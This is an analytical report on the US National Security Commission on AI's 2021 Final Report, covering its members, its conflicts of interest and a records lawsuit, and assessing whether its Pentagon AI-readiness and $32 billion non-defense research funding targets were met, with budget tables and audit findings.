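# The 2021 Final Report of the US National Security Commission on AI and how its targets and warnings turned out

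## The commission and what it asked for in March 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary body that advised the US Congress and President on AI and national security. Congress created it in August 2018, and it closed in October 2021. Its main product was the Final Report, a 756-page strategy that its 15 members approved on 1 March 2021.

Congress created the Commission through Section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the yearly law that sets defense policy. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the Final Report, Congress wanted advice on national competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics and data standards, among other things. The secretaries of defense and commerce and the senior Democrats and Republicans on six congressional committees chose the members, according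 to a history of the Commission by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The original law would have ended the Commission in October 2020, but Congress extended it by a year.

Eric Schmidt chaired the commission. He had run Google from 2001 to 2011 and in 2019 was still a technical adviser to its parent company, Alphabet. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Four other members held senior jobs at big technology companies: Safra Catz at Oracle, Andy Jassy at Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google's cloud business. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, and Gilman Louie had run it before him. Most of the remaining members were scientists, heads of research institutes or former officials, such as Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Mignon Clyburn, a former federal communications commissioner.

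### The Final Report

The Final Report has two parts of eight chapters each. The first, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers threats, the military, the intelligence agencies and civil liberties. The second, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers China, research funding, immigration, patents and computer chips. NSCAI's *The Final Report* describes its accompanying "Blueprints for Action" as detailed steps for each part of the government. The commissioners also drafted bills and executive orders so that a willing Congress or President could start at once.

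In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They argued that rivals were already using AI for disinformation and building it into their armed forces. The US government had only a few small AI programs, although the business leaders on the Commission knew from experience that large institutions could adopt the technology. Schmidt and Work said the worst shortage was of people. They also said the country no longer made the most advanced chips, most of which came from a single plant separated from China by 110 miles of water.

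Schmidt and Work wanted a White House council on technology, a new academy to train civil servants for digital work, perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking, and $40 billion a year for federal AI research, which they called "a modest down payment". The $40 billion included $8 billion for defense and $32 billion for non-defense research.

Three claims in the Final Report had dates attached:

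- The Department of Defense (the Pentagon) should be "AI-ready" by 2025, with the foundations in place for using AI widely.
- Federal funding for AI research and development outside defense should reach $32 billion a year by fiscal year 2026.
- China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change.

### How to judge a target and a warning

The first two claims are recommendations, so they can be met or missed but not true or false. A missed recommendation may still have been good advice that Congress declined to fund, and one that was met may have been met for reasons unrelated to the Commission.

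The warning about China is a forecast that can be tested only "if current trends do not change", and the commission published it to get someone to change them. Suppose Congress is alarmed and spends heavily, and China stays behind. The forecast would not have failed, because its condition was not met, and nobody would learn what would have happened if the trends had continued.

To use invented numbers, a commissioner in 2021 might have given China a 70% chance of overtaking the United States if the United States did nothing and a 20% chance if it acted, and thought action as likely as not. The overall chance of China overtaking would then be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20%, or 45%. With these numbers, even someone who fully believed the warning should have thought it slightly more likely that China would *not* overtake. China's failure to get ahead would count squarely against the forecast only if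 trends had stayed as they were for the whole decade.

At a hearing on 12 March 2021, Elise Stefanik, the senior Republican on the House subcommittee that oversaw the Commission's work, gave one reading of which trends the forecast depended on. In the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), she described the condition as a failure to fix the country's organization and investment by 2025. On her reading, the recommendations and the forecast are linked, and progress on the first two claims is a rough measure of whether the condition of the third still holds. A looser reading would also count changes that the government had no hand in, such as a surge of private investment. A looser condition makes the forecast harder to prove wrong, which is a weakness even if it is a sensible way to get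 Congress's attention.

Understanding the money target requires some budget terms. The US government's fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal year 2026 ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. A program can have three different figures for the same year. The *request* is what the President asks Congress for. The *authorization* is what Congress permits, usually in a law that also sets policy. The *appropriation* is what Congress provides in a separate law, and for most research programs only the appropriation gives an agency money to spend.

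Announcements often fail to distinguish between budget requests, authorizations and appropriations. In 2022, for example, senators included an extra $75 million in their version of the next defense authorization act for carrying out the Commission's recommendations. The bill would only have authorized the spending, and agencies could not have used the money without an appropriation. The Commission asked for $32 billion in funding, so a request or an authorization for that amount would also fall short.

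### The reception

Most of the early coverage led with China and the cost. Marine Corps Times opened with the call for billions of dollars and the warning that China could topple the United States, and quoted Catz: "We meant this to be a wakeup call." Schmidt was a little more measured that day and thought the United States was still ahead but China was catching up, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*.

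At the March hearing, members of both parties praised the Commission's work. The subcommittee's chairman, James Langevin, counted more than 100 recommendations, over 50 of them within his own committee's jurisdiction. Lawmakers had already put 13 provisions based on the Commission's earlier advice into the defense act for fiscal year 2021. By June 2022, 54 pieces of legislation written by the Commission had been enacted, according to *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022), a profile of Schmidt in the magazine The Wire China. That is a lot for an advisory body, but the count gives little indication of whether the big, costly items were among them.

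Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who headed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, would have to do much of the work the Commission asked for. In March 2021 he responded by naming culture and process as the biggest barriers to adopting AI. The Pentagon would have to "get out of its own way" to meet the 2025 goal, in the words of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yll Bajraktari* page, which collects its stories about the Commission's executive director. GovCIO Media's *How to Keep US Competitive in AI for National Security* includes an example Groen gave that month. When an Air Force base needed data from the Navy, someone had to copy it onto a hard drive and fly it there.

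About half of the recommendations concerned defense, and Groen said, "We're already working on two-thirds of them," as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Get US ‘AI Ready’ By 2025* (2021). That shows willingness, but "working on" is an easy standard to meet, and an agency head has every reason to use it. But a month later, asking himself whether the Pentagon was moving fast enough, he said, "I lay awake at night and say the answer is no," according to FedScoop's *Six months into JAIC 2.0, DOD still needs to move faster*.

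At the same April briefing, Work said the Pentagon should set performance goals for AI readiness by the end of fiscal year 2021, on 30 September (Rev, *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). So the Commission set its 2025 deadline while still asking the Pentagon to work out how to measure progress toward it.

Jeffrey Ding, a Stanford researcher who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, did not accept the Commission's picture of China. He told Northrop that there was "an incentive to trump up China's AI capabilities" and that he saw an enduring American lead. He also doubted that AI would have a huge impact on national security or the economy within the decade. His forecasts cover nearly the same period as the Commission's, and he could be wrong about AI's impact even if he is right about the American lead.

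EPIC objected for different reasons. The commissioners had proposed impact assessments, independent audits and stronger privacy oversight, but no binding limits on how the government could use AI, and they had declined to back a ban on autonomous weapons.

### Who stood to gain

The commission asked for tens of billions of dollars for AI, and its 15 members included executives of Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. On the day of the vote, Defense One asked the commissioners about this possible conflict of interest. Horvitz answered that they had consulted academics and civil society groups, and that he had abstained from work on the recommendations about the government's relations with the private sector.

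Schmidt's position drew the most scrutiny. In 2022 he still owned about $5.3 billion of Alphabet stock, Northrop reported, and he sat on the board of Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military. Kate Kaye at Protocol and Eamon Javers at CNBC published the fullest reporting on his other holdings that October. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) summarized their findings in a letter to the defense secretary. She wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies, and that his venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed companies that won federal contracts while he chaired the Commission. He had also invested in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. He had disclosed that stake to the government, but the public learned of it only later.

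Warren quoted Protocol's statement that the Air Force had picked Rebellion Defense to receive "up to $950 million" in contracts. That figure is a ceiling, and the actual award Northrop reported was an Air Force contract worth $1.5 million. Northrop also found no evidence that any company in which Schmidt had invested got special treatment. A spokesperson said that the commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies and would recuse themselves if they saw a conflict. In her letter, Warren asked the Pentagon whether it had granted Schmidt any ethics waivers or told him to recuse himself from any matters, but she made no finding of wrongdoing.

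*Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, published by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project in April 2024, reported that Schmidt's private foundation put almost $17 million into a fund that channels money to Hillhouse Capital, an investor in many Chinese AI companies. The foundation did this in 2019, while Schmidt was warning about Chinese AI. The group also obtained emails in which an employee of Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, asked the Commission's staff to help find people Schmidt might meet in China "in a personal capacity". A research director at the Commission was "happy to help out", but it is not known what the staff then suggested.

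So Schmidt had money invested on both sides of the race he was describing. None of this makes the Commission's claims false, but in 2021 it was a good reason not to accept on trust how large it said the threat was or how much money it said was needed.

### The fight over open records

In its first year, the Commission received more than 100 briefings and met in full five times, but the public could attend none of those meetings. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) began asking for records in February 2019 and sued that September. Judge Trevor McFadden denied a preliminary injunction, but in December 2019 he ruled that the Commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people demand existing documents. In June 2020 he ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings, applied as well, rejecting the Commission's argument that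 it couldn't be subject to both laws.

The two sides settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). The documents that came out included the ethics disclosure form Schmidt had filed. EPIC (2021) pointed out that it was 38 pages long, while such forms are usually no longer than a dozen.

In the Preface, the commissioners described transparency as one of two principles that had guided them. They listed five public sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation, more than 2,500 pages of released material and over 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. The public could follow the debate for the second half of the Commission's life. But the commissioners attributed the public sessions to the Commission's status as a federal advisory committee and did not mention in that passage that a judge had ordered them to open their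 meetings.

### Closure and successor

The Commission's mandate ended in October 2021. On October 5, Schmidt launched a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), with Work among its leaders and Bajraktari as chief executive. *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) describes SCSP as modeled on a Cold War study group that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. About a dozen of the Commission's staff joined SCSP. Schmidt pays for the project, which operates as part of the same Schmidt family foundation that invested in the Hillhouse fund.

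The open-records laws that EPIC had used against the Commission don't apply to SCSP, because it is a private foundation. SCSP was still active in June 2025, when Goldman (2025) found Schmidt at the center of its AI exhibition in Washington, among drones, Army officers and job seekers. Two months earlier, he had told a House committee that AI was developing faster than government and society could adapt. In his prepared testimony, Schmidt (2025) wrote that "this is what we saw coming" at the Commission.

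## Whether the Pentagon was "AI-ready" by 2025

In *Chapter 3* of its report, on AI and warfare, the Commission defined an AI-ready Pentagon as one whose troops had "baseline digital literacy" and the infrastructure and software for "ubiquitous AI integration in training, exercises, and operations". This definition is hard to test because the Commission didn't put a number on "ubiquitous" or specify how many troops had to be literate or how much they had to know.

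The commissioners named some parts of AI readiness that are easier to check. The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* lists the foundations due by 2025 as a common digital infrastructure, a digitally literate workforce, and faster processes for buying, budgeting and oversight. By the end of 2021, the Pentagon was also to set performance goals for AI readiness and define the architecture of a joint warfighting network. It was to spend $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion, as Marine Corps Times reported. The commissioners never said how many of these six parts the Pentagon had to complete to count as AI-ready, so the only fair way to judge the outcome is to assess each part separately.

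### Infrastructure and the office in charge of it

The Pentagon had little or no chance of building the AI-based command networks it was planning unless it put the infrastructure in place first, according to FedScoop's *AI commission tells DOD to get AI infrastructure ready by 2025*, which covered a January 2021 draft. In that draft, NSCAI described military data as "stovepiped, messy, or often discarded". The commissioners wanted a single "digital ecosystem" for the whole department, with a catalog linking its scattered data stores, a marketplace of shared software and trained models, and cloud computing at prices agreed in advance. Every new joint program would have to follow the design, and existing programs would have to work with it by 2025 wherever possible.

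The commissioners expected Groen's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to be the hub of this work. Instead, the Pentagon merged it into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), established in 2021 as the equal of the research and engineering office. Plumb and Horowitz (2025) write in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that the CDAO was supposed to turn stalled prototypes into tools that people used. Radha Plumb used to run the CDAO, and Michael Horowitz is a former Pentagon official now at the Council on Foreign Relations. In August 2025, four months before the deadline, the Pentagon moved the CDAO inside the research and engineering office. Plumb and Horowitz called this a demotion.

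The CDAO published a strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI in November 2023. Its goals, as listed by MilitarySpot, included shared infrastructure, better basic data management and more digital talent. These are close to what the Commission had listed nearly three years earlier, and the Pentagon was still describing them as foundations to invest in.

In December 2025, the last month of the deadline year, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give millions of its personnel access to commercial AI tools (DefenseScoop, 2026). It was the biggest visible piece of common infrastructure. The Commission would have welcomed shared access to chatbots and similar tools, but GenAI.mil falls well short of a common system for the underlying data.

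### The joint network

The Pentagon began a project for a joint network in 2019, two years before the Commission reported. The project, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), is meant to connect sensors and commanders across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. It would replace "swivel chair" analysis, the military's term for reading data off one system and typing it into another.

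The most thorough public check on CJADC2 is *Defense Command and Control* (April 2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or to track progress toward its goals. Six years in, the services were pursuing their own projects largely in isolation, which GAO thought would probably deliver the network "much more slowly and inefficiently, if at all". Overly strict classification was keeping commanders from sharing data, and officials didn't know of anyone working on a solution. CJADC2's leaders told GAO that such problems were beyond their purview.

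Plumb and Horowitz give a much more positive account. They write that CJADC2 went from widespread criticism to a minimum working capability in 18 months, and that the military deployed it around the world six months later. Plumb led the office responsible, so she knows the work well but also has a stake in how it looks. The two accounts don't really conflict, because the Pentagon can put useful software into its headquarters without having what the Commission asked for, an architecture that every service must build to. *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (The Watch, April 2026) still described CJADC2 as an effort to integrate sensors, systems and decision-making tools.

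The performance goals were also late. In December 2024, three years after the Commission's target date, the Pentagon issued a plan introducing the approach the CDAO would use to assess AI performance across the department, according to the status notes on GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of how the Pentagon buys AI.

### Buying AI

The January 2021 draft described the Pentagon's budget process as nearly identical to the one it adopted in 1961. The process works better for ships and tanks, which take years to design and then change little, than for software that needs updating every few weeks.

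When GAO looked at AI purchases in June 2023, many parts of the Pentagon were already buying or building AI, but the department had no overall guidance on how to do it and no timetable for writing any. The CDAO ran Tradewind, an online marketplace meant to speed up purchases. The Pentagon agreed to write the guidance, and by May 2025 it had a draft decision aid in internal review. The Army, Navy and Air Force were waiting for the CDAO's AI strategy before writing their own rules, and the Air Force expected to finish in January 2026, after the 2025 deadline.

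Larger reforms came only around the end of 2025. A Pentagon memorandum that November set out to turn the defense acquisition system into a "warfighting acquisition system", according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed with a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026, just after the deadline year ended. GAO later examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and still found basic gaps. It recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from what they buy.

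The Replicator program tested whether the Pentagon could bypass its slow procurement system. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced it in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the program had fallen short. Some of the drones were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make in large numbers. The Pentagon handed the work to a new group under Special Operations Command. Replicator missed its target by a wide margin, though it got some drones to the military far faster than a normal weapons program would have.

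### The missing workforce

NSCAI's *Chapter 6* argued that the government was short of skilled people less because of pay than because technologists doubted they could do meaningful work there with modern tools, a doubt that was too often justified.

The chapter makes two main proposals for recruiting new people. A US Digital Service Academy would be a full university modeled on the five military academies, but its graduates would become civilian officials. A National Reserve Digital Corps would let technologists keep their ordinary jobs and work for the government at least 38 days a year. Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) lists $40 million for the academy and $16 million for the reserve corps in the first year, together less than 1% of the $8 billion the Commission wanted for defense AI research. Congress had created neither the academy nor the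 corps by the end of 2025.

In December 2023 GAO reported, in another review titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that the Pentagon also could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. The department had written descriptions of AI roles but had not made anyone responsible for labeling the actual jobs in its personnel systems. It answered in August 2024 that it would label the jobs by September 2026 and finish the related guidance by March 2027, and that it needed more money to do so. As of September 2025 it had given GAO no further update. On that schedule, the work would be finished 15 months after the Pentagon was supposed to be AI-ready.

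The Commission also wanted ordinary troops to be able to use AI. In December 2025, 80,000 Pentagon personnel were using commercial AI tools, according to figures from its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, quoted in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). That is about 2% of a workforce of roughly 3.5 million. The count probably leaves out chatbots that the services built themselves, so the true share was higher, but it is still hard to call AI use "ubiquitous".

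The Commission's 2021 definition of readiness included digital literacy, but training still lagged in 2026. That August, the research institute RAND recommended short "just-in-time" courses in AI and data for Air Force and Space Force officers and suggested that technological fluency may need to become "a core element of warfighter readiness", as quoted in Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026).

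### The $8 billion

Whether the Pentagon reached $8 billion depends on what one counts.

The Pentagon's own budget summaries for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 each requested $1.8 billion for AI. The market research firm Deltek searched the 2025 request for keywords and counted $20.9 billion, including $19.8 billion for research, development and testing (*Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget*, 2024). But Deltek included the entire budget of any program that used AI even in part, because the budget documents don't break the spending down further. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, much of it for the aircraft, boats and other vehicles themselves.

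The narrow count matches the target better because the Commission started from about $1.5 billion, which is close to $1.8 billion and far from $20.9 billion. By Deltek's method, the Pentagon was already at about $23 billion in fiscal year 2023, so a goal of $8 billion would make no sense. All the figures for 2025 and 2026 are requests, so they don't show what Congress provided. Actual spending on AI research is probably above $1.8 billion, since some of it is in programs with other names, but there is no good evidence that it reached $8 billion by 2025.

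### What changed in 2026

Use of AI grew quickly after the deadline. Michael said that by June 2026, 1.5 million Pentagon personnel, about 43% of the workforce, were using commercial AI tools. By April, staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 "agents", programs that can carry out a series of steps on their own. In May the Pentagon announced partnerships with eight suppliers: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Executives from four of the eight had sat on the Commission.

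This is the best evidence that the Pentagon has become AI-ready, if somewhat late. A platform is now open to nearly everyone, so access is no longer the main obstacle. The evidence also counts against part of Plumb and Horowitz's August 2025 argument, their prediction that the CDAO's move into the research office would slow adoption. Use of commercial tools then grew almost nineteenfold in six months under the official who runs that office.

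Plumb and Horowitz's broader complaint was that the Pentagon runs impressive pilots that never scale, and the user numbers are only partial evidence against it. They had in mind work such as drafting contracts in hours rather than weeks, predicting when aircraft will need repair, and running operations centers. A person who asks a chatbot one question may count as a user, but that doesn't change how a unit trains or fights. Michael's example was a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours and that AI could help produce in five. That saves considerable time if the report is good, but it is an anecdote from the man in charge of the program, and Rogelberg noted that the quality of the work remains unproven.

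Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies propose a better test in *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*. They call for "uplift studies", in which people do the same military task with and without AI and researchers compare the results. They found little work of this kind. The number of studies testing large language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% of the total concerned defense, and most of those were about cyberattacks and biosecurity. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has published guidelines for testing AI, but Jensen and Atalan say there is no active collection of tests built around military tasks.

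The search covered a public archive, so it would miss any secret military tests, and CSIS is promoting its own set of defense tests. Still, it would be surprising if secret testing had kept up with 1.5 million users. The Atlantic Council has likewise urged the Pentagon to test AI in battlefield conditions absent from its training and to clarify who has authority over these systems.

The military has used AI in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The paper later reported that commanders had also used Claude during the strikes on Iran to assess intelligence and identify targets, among other tasks. These uses fall under the "operations" part of the Commission's definition, although reports of use don't show how much the tool helped.

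By the time of the Iran strikes, the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November. The majority's reasoning seems to apply to any supplier that keeps some control over its models. In 2021 the Commission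 had warned that agencies relying solely on contractors would lose the ability to judge what they were buying. Having eight suppliers protects the Pentagon against losing one of them, but does little to build expertise inside the department.

### Verdict by part

| Part | Due | State at the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common digital infrastructure | 2025 | GenAI.mil open for a few weeks; data systems still separate | Partly met |
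| Digitally literate workforce | 2025 | AI workforce not identified; about 2% using commercial tools | Missed |
| Faster buying and budgeting | 2025 | Major reform ordered in November; AI guidance unfinished | Mostly missed |
| Readiness performance goals | End of 2021 | Assessment approach introduced in December 2024 | Missed, then partly met |
| Joint network architecture | End of 2021 | Some tools in use; no framework as of April | Missed |
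| $8 billion a year for AI research | 2025 | $1.8 billion requested on the narrow count | Probably missed |

A table for June 2026 would show more progress on infrastructure and everyday use of AI, but not much more on the rest. That month, the DoD Inspector General began checking what the department had done about earlier advice on AI, according to its *Project Announcement* (2026).

### The intelligence agencies

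The Commission set the same 2025 deadline for the intelligence agencies, and expected intelligence to benefit from AI more than any other national security mission. It asked for $1 billion for the agencies' computing in fiscal year 2022 and another $9 billion in later years. Outsiders can say far less about how this turned out, because most of the agencies' budgets and audits are secret.

The Cipher Brief reports that the CIA has a system called OSIRIS, which uses language models to summarize large amounts of publicly available information and answer analysts' questions through a chatbot. Progress elsewhere is uneven. Satellite images and intercepted signals suit AI because there is so much data, while running spies is harder to speed up. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has predicted that analysts will treat AI as a daily "co-worker" in a few years, which suggests that they don't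 yet.

The Pentagon launched Maven, one of the best-known military AI projects, in 2017 to recognize objects in drone footage. In February 2026, inspectors completed an evaluation of how well the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated it. The report might show whether that agency was AI-ready, but the DoD Inspector General lists it by title and marks it classified.

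## Whether non-defense AI research funding reached $32 billion by 2026

Federal funding for AI research outside defense fell far short of $32 billion. It was about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, and the President asked Congress for about $2.2 billion for fiscal year 2026. The government has not yet published what agencies spent in 2026, but the total is very unlikely to be much more than a tenth of the target.

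### The target and its arithmetic

*Accelerating AI Innovation*, the detailed plan that accompanies Chapter 11 of NSCAI's Final Report, set the target. It called on Congress to double non-defense AI research funding every year from a "baseline of $1 billion in Fiscal Year 2020" and to reach $32 billion by fiscal year 2026.

Those two instructions don't match. Doubling every year from $1 billion in 2020 gives $32 billion in 2025 and $64 billion in 2026. To reach $32 billion in 2026, the doubling has to start from $1 billion in 2021. The slower path is the fairer test, because $32 billion is the figure Schmidt and Work gave in their letter and the one people quoted afterwards.

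The baseline has a problem too. The commissioners described the $1 billion as money "spent" in fiscal year 2020, but their source was a budget document from September 2019, before that year had begun. The number is really the President's request, which was $973.5 million according to AIwire's *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020). Congress provided a little more. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* puts the request for 2021 at $1.5 billion, 34.4% above what Congress had enacted for 2020, so the enacted amount was about $1.1 billion. (NITRD is the federal program that coordinates computing research and publishes the official yearly count.)

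The doubling matters much more than an error of $100 million, which is tiny next to $32 billion. The first step on the slower path adds $1 billion and the last adds $16 billion, almost twice the 2021 budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of computer science. The commissioners also wanted total federal research spending to grow by about $15 billion a year until it reached 1% of GDP. In the final year, the increase for AI would have been larger than this total increase, so funding for other research would have had to shrink.

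In 2020, the White House promised to double non-defense AI research funding by fiscal year 2022. The Commission asked for it to double every year.

### Why the commissioners wanted the money

The commissioners thought universities were losing the ability to do AI research. Professors were leaving for industry and graduate students were following them, so fewer people remained to train the next generation. Work on technical and ethical standards was also falling behind the technology.

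The commission wanted public money to go to research that companies might neglect. Its list included methods for testing AI systems, defenses against people who try to fool them, privacy protections, learning from less labeled data, and progress "toward more general AI".

The commission's best evidence of a funding shortage came from the National Science Foundation (NSF). In 2019, NSF funded $188 million of core AI research and rejected another $178 million in highly rated proposals for lack of funds. In 2020, it funded seven national AI research institutes, although it judged more than 30 applications worth supporting.

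This is good evidence for spending more, but the gap it shows is in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The commissioners priced several new programs individually: more institutes, two kinds of research award, shared computing, public data sets and an open database of general knowledge. At full size, these come to about $655 million a year. A new National Technology Foundation would have had $20 billion a year, but AI was only one of eight technologies it was meant to cover. Even if all of that had gone to AI, more than $10 billion of the annual $32 billion would have been left for existing agencies, and the plan doesn't divide it among them. The commissioners seem to have reached $32 billion by choosing a growth rate rather than by adding up the cost of needed research.

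### What the government spent

NITRD divides AI research funding into two categories. *Core* funding goes to research that is mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine vision. *Cross-cutting* funding goes to the AI part of research that is mainly about something else, such as robots or the management of large data sets. The Commission's baseline included both.

NITRD has also changed what it counts. The tables in NITRD (2021) leave the AI entries blank for the Pentagon and for DARPA, its advanced research agency, so the early "nondefense" totals excluded them. NITRD has included both since the supplement for fiscal year 2023. One of its web pages still calls the figures "nondefense" while listing the Space Force and other military bodies among the agencies. Under that label, the 2025 request appears to be $3.3 billion, but the civilian part was $2.6 billion.

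The table below excludes the Pentagon and DARPA in every year. It includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains nuclear weapons, because NITRD's original non-defense totals did. The amount is small, $82 million in the 2026 request.

| Fiscal year | Path to $32 billion | Core AI funding | Core plus cross-cutting | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | $0.8 billion | about $1.1 billion | Core actual, total enacted |
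| 2021 | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | Core actual, total requested |
| 2022 | $2 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion | Core enacted, total requested |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $1.3 billion | $2.5 billion | Actual |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.1 billion | Actual |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.3 billion | Estimate |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $1.3 billion | $2.2 billion | Request |

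The last three rows come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). For 2024, core funding was $2,237.0 million, including $681.7 million for defense, and cross-cutting funding was $1,674.3 million, including $123.9 million for defense. Subtracting the defense funding leaves $3,105.7 million. The same subtraction gives $3,336.8 million for 2025 and $2,186.7 million for 2026. The 2023 row comes from NITRD (2024). NITRD's actual total for 2022, $2.9 billion, includes defense and isn't broken down by agency, so the table uses the earlier non-defense request.

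Non-defense AI research funding kept up with the path to $32 billion at first, when the yearly targets were low. It was about 62% of the target in 2023, 39% in 2024 and 21% in 2025.

At face value, non-defense AI funding tripled between 2020 and 2025, growing by about 24% a year. By comparison, all unclassified federal computing and AI research, including defense, grew by about 6% a year from 2021 to the 2025 request, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*. Even at 24% a year, non-defense AI funding would not reach $32 billion until the mid-2030s.

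Some of the growth is probably relabeling. NITRD's November 2024 tables implied that Congress had provided $2.3 billion in non-defense AI funding for fiscal year 2024. In May 2026, the figure for the same year was $3.1 billion, including about $78 million in supplemental money that the older figure left out. NITRD says actual spending tends to exceed requests in priority areas because agencies fund more proposals, and something similar may have happened here.

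Figures from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which accounts for about 40% of the 2024 total, suggest another explanation. In the older tables, NIH counted $400 million of its $1.31 billion program on large data sets as AI. In the newer ones, it counted $535 million of a $1.33 billion program. The program had hardly grown, but the share counted as AI had risen from 30% to 40%. NIH also counted 40% of the program as AI in 2025 and 2026, so the share looks more like a rule of thumb than a count of projects.

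Core funding, which is harder to inflate this way, grew more slowly, roughly doubling between 2020 and 2025. NSF's core AI funding stayed flat at around $550 million a year from 2023 to 2025, while AI went from a specialist subject to a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

Funding did not reach the Commission's $32 billion target for non-defense AI research under any definition of AI. In 2025 the whole federal computing research portfolio, including defense, networking, cybersecurity and supercomputers, was $11.6 billion, just over a third of the target.

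### Why the money did not come

Congress came closest to the Commission's ambitions with the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which authorized about $81 billion for NSF over five years. Congress never appropriated as much as the act authorized. For fiscal year 2024, the act authorized about $15.6 billion and Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

Part of the reason was the debt-ceiling agreement of June 2023, which capped non-defense spending for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Under the cap, doubling AI research funding meant cutting other programs, which agencies resist. The chip subsidies avoided this problem because the 2022 act provided the money directly.

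In May 2024, three years after the Final Report, a bipartisan group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a roadmap for AI policy. They adopted the Commission's figure and called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI "innovation" as soon as possible. They suggested emergency appropriations to close the funding gap, then about $29 billion a year. The roadmap was not a bill and provided no money.

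The second Trump administration's request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut non-defense AI research funding by about 34% from the 2025 estimate. AI funding would have fallen by about 41% at NIH and 42% at NSF. The NITRD document that gives these figures describes the request as "targeted, coordinated, and performance-driven" and links it to the administration's plan for American dominance in AI.

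The budget request proposed cutting NSF's computing research by 57% overall but its core AI research by only 25%. It therefore did give AI priority, but within a much smaller budget for civilian science.

Congress rejected most of the President's proposed cuts to the main research agencies. He had asked for about $3.9 billion for NSF, and in January 2026 Congress gave it about $8.75 billion. The $2.2 billion in the table is therefore probably less than agencies spent. If they kept AI research at its 2025 level, the final figure will be about $3.3 billion. NITRD warns that its 2026 numbers don't necessarily reflect final spending.

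### The foundation, the institutes and the shared computers

The commissioners attached three large proposals to the funding target, and each survived in some form.

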